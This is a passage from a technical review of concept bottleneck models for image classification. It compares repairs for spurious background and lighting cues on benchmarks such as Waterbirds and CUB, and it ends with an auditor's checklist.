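An edge map also can't show that a breast is yellow, so this repair suits concepts about parts and shapes but would ruin most of CUB's colour concepts. Many later CBMs use frozen encoders such as CLIP, which were trained on colour images, so adding the filter would usually mean retraining the encoder.

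In 2024, Kim and colleagues filtered the concept list before training a CBM. GPT-3 proposed concepts, and LLaVA described every training image in a sentence. The researchers treated words in the descriptions that correlated strongly with a class, such as "tree" with landbirds, as potential spurious cues and dropped concepts that resembled them. LLaVA then labelled the remaining concepts in each image, and the researchers trained the CBM on those labels.

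On Waterbirds, this CBM reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 72.6% for an ordinary classifier and 85.0% for a CBM with human labels. How the model learns its concepts evidently mattered far more than whether the concept list includes water. With the same 112 bird attributes, the post-hoc CBM scored 31.6% and a CBM with LLaVA's labels scored 80.8%.

LLaVA's labels were still poor. Measured against CUB's labels, LLaVA found 92% of the attributes that were present, but only 21% of its "present" answers were right. The resulting model was robust to the background even though its concepts were not trustworthy, which is another reason not to judge a concept repair by worst-group accuracy. The background caused some of LLaVA's mistakes, and removing it before querying LLaVA helped. For example, the share of can-opener pictures labelled "wood material" fell from 21% to 3%.

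The method needs little human labour, but Kim and colleagues chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires knowing each image's background. Their search for cues also depends on LLaVA's one-sentence descriptions, which seldom mention exposure or cropping. An auditor could measure brightness and object size and correlate them with the labels in the same way.

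Later results don't give a clear ranking of these repairs. On its own, the post-hoc CBM had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 25.8% in Enouen and Galhotra's study, 31.6% in Kim and colleagues' and 57.9% in Eisenberg and colleagues'. The studies used different encoders and concept lists, and that 32-point range is larger than most of the improvements, so a repair's gain over its own starting model is more informative than its final score.

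### Training changes that did not restore locality

Raman and colleagues tried three general remedies for overfitting on their synthetic triangles and squares, and none made the concept scores local. They measured the worst-case change in the scores, which can range from 0 to 1.

- Early stopping: models trained for at least 30 epochs had perfect concept accuracy and a worst-case change of at least 0.9. No stopping point combined perfect accuracy with a small change.
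- Weight decay, which penalises large weights: heavy use brought the change down to 0.5 but also lowered accuracy.
- Adversarial training, which includes deliberately misleading images: the change stayed between 0.6 and 0.9, and for the models with few layers it was larger than without the treatment.

None of these methods specifies which region belongs to which concept, so they can only make the model less sensitive in general. The experiments used small networks and images with two shapes, and the worst-case search is a severe test. They don't show whether the same methods would improve results when a part is covered or blurred in real photographs.

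### From diagnosis to repair

The table lists what each repair requires, what it cost in the experiments, and a test that the repair hasn't been trained to pass.

| Repair | Labels or other input | Accuracy cost | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBDebug | Someone to mark the spurious concepts | 7.5 points on CelebA, none on Waterbirds or MetaShift | Worst-group accuracy, then removal tests on the concepts the model now uses |
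| Minimal CBM | Concept labels | 2–4 points on photographs, up to 75 when the concepts don't determine the class | Change in scores between matched bright and dark pictures |
| EA-CBM | Concept labels and region masks, on 5% of images or more | Little, compared with other CBMs trained on concept labels | Changing the attribute, or removing the part with a new kind of fill |
| Part-specific attention | Concept labels, part positions on about 27 images | Within 1 point | Removing the part's pixels, and moving the bird within the frame |
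| Region-based CBM | Class labels and pretrained models | Average accuracy on Waterbirds 85.7%, against 97.3% for an ordinary classifier | Changing the background behind the same object |
| Colour-invariant input | Concept labels, no colour concepts | 1–2 points | Change in concept logits when only the exposure changes |
| Filtered list with LLaVA's labels | Backgrounds of validation images | Average accuracy on Waterbirds 94.2%, against 98.4% with human labels | Predicting the background from the scores, and checking labels by hand |

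An auditor can work through the possible faults in this order:

1. If people can't see the evidence in the picture the model receives, change the camera, crop or resolution, or let the model answer "not visible".
2. If the labels never separate the concept from the cue, collect or make images that do. Varied combinations of concepts help here, as do instance-level labels, which made Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based model rely less on the head.
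3. If the concept scores are sound but the class depends on an undesired concept, use CBDebug or its weights alone.
4. If removing an unrelated part changes a score as much as removing the named one, constrain where the evidence comes from. EA-CBM's removal objective addresses this most directly. Small-patch models are an alternative when a loss of accuracy is acceptable.
5. If the score depends on the right part but shifts with light, position or size, balance that condition against the concept with weights or edited copies. Then add the Minimal CBM penalty if differences remain. For concepts about shape, a colour-invariant input is worth trying.
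6. If only noise or blur moves the score, consider pruning the concepts with a high $d_k$, after checking that the stable ones use the right evidence.

After each repair, the auditor should repeat the test that found the fault and compare the result with that of a model retrained for just as long without the repair. The auditor should also repeat the other tests, because a score that no longer follows the background may now follow the head.
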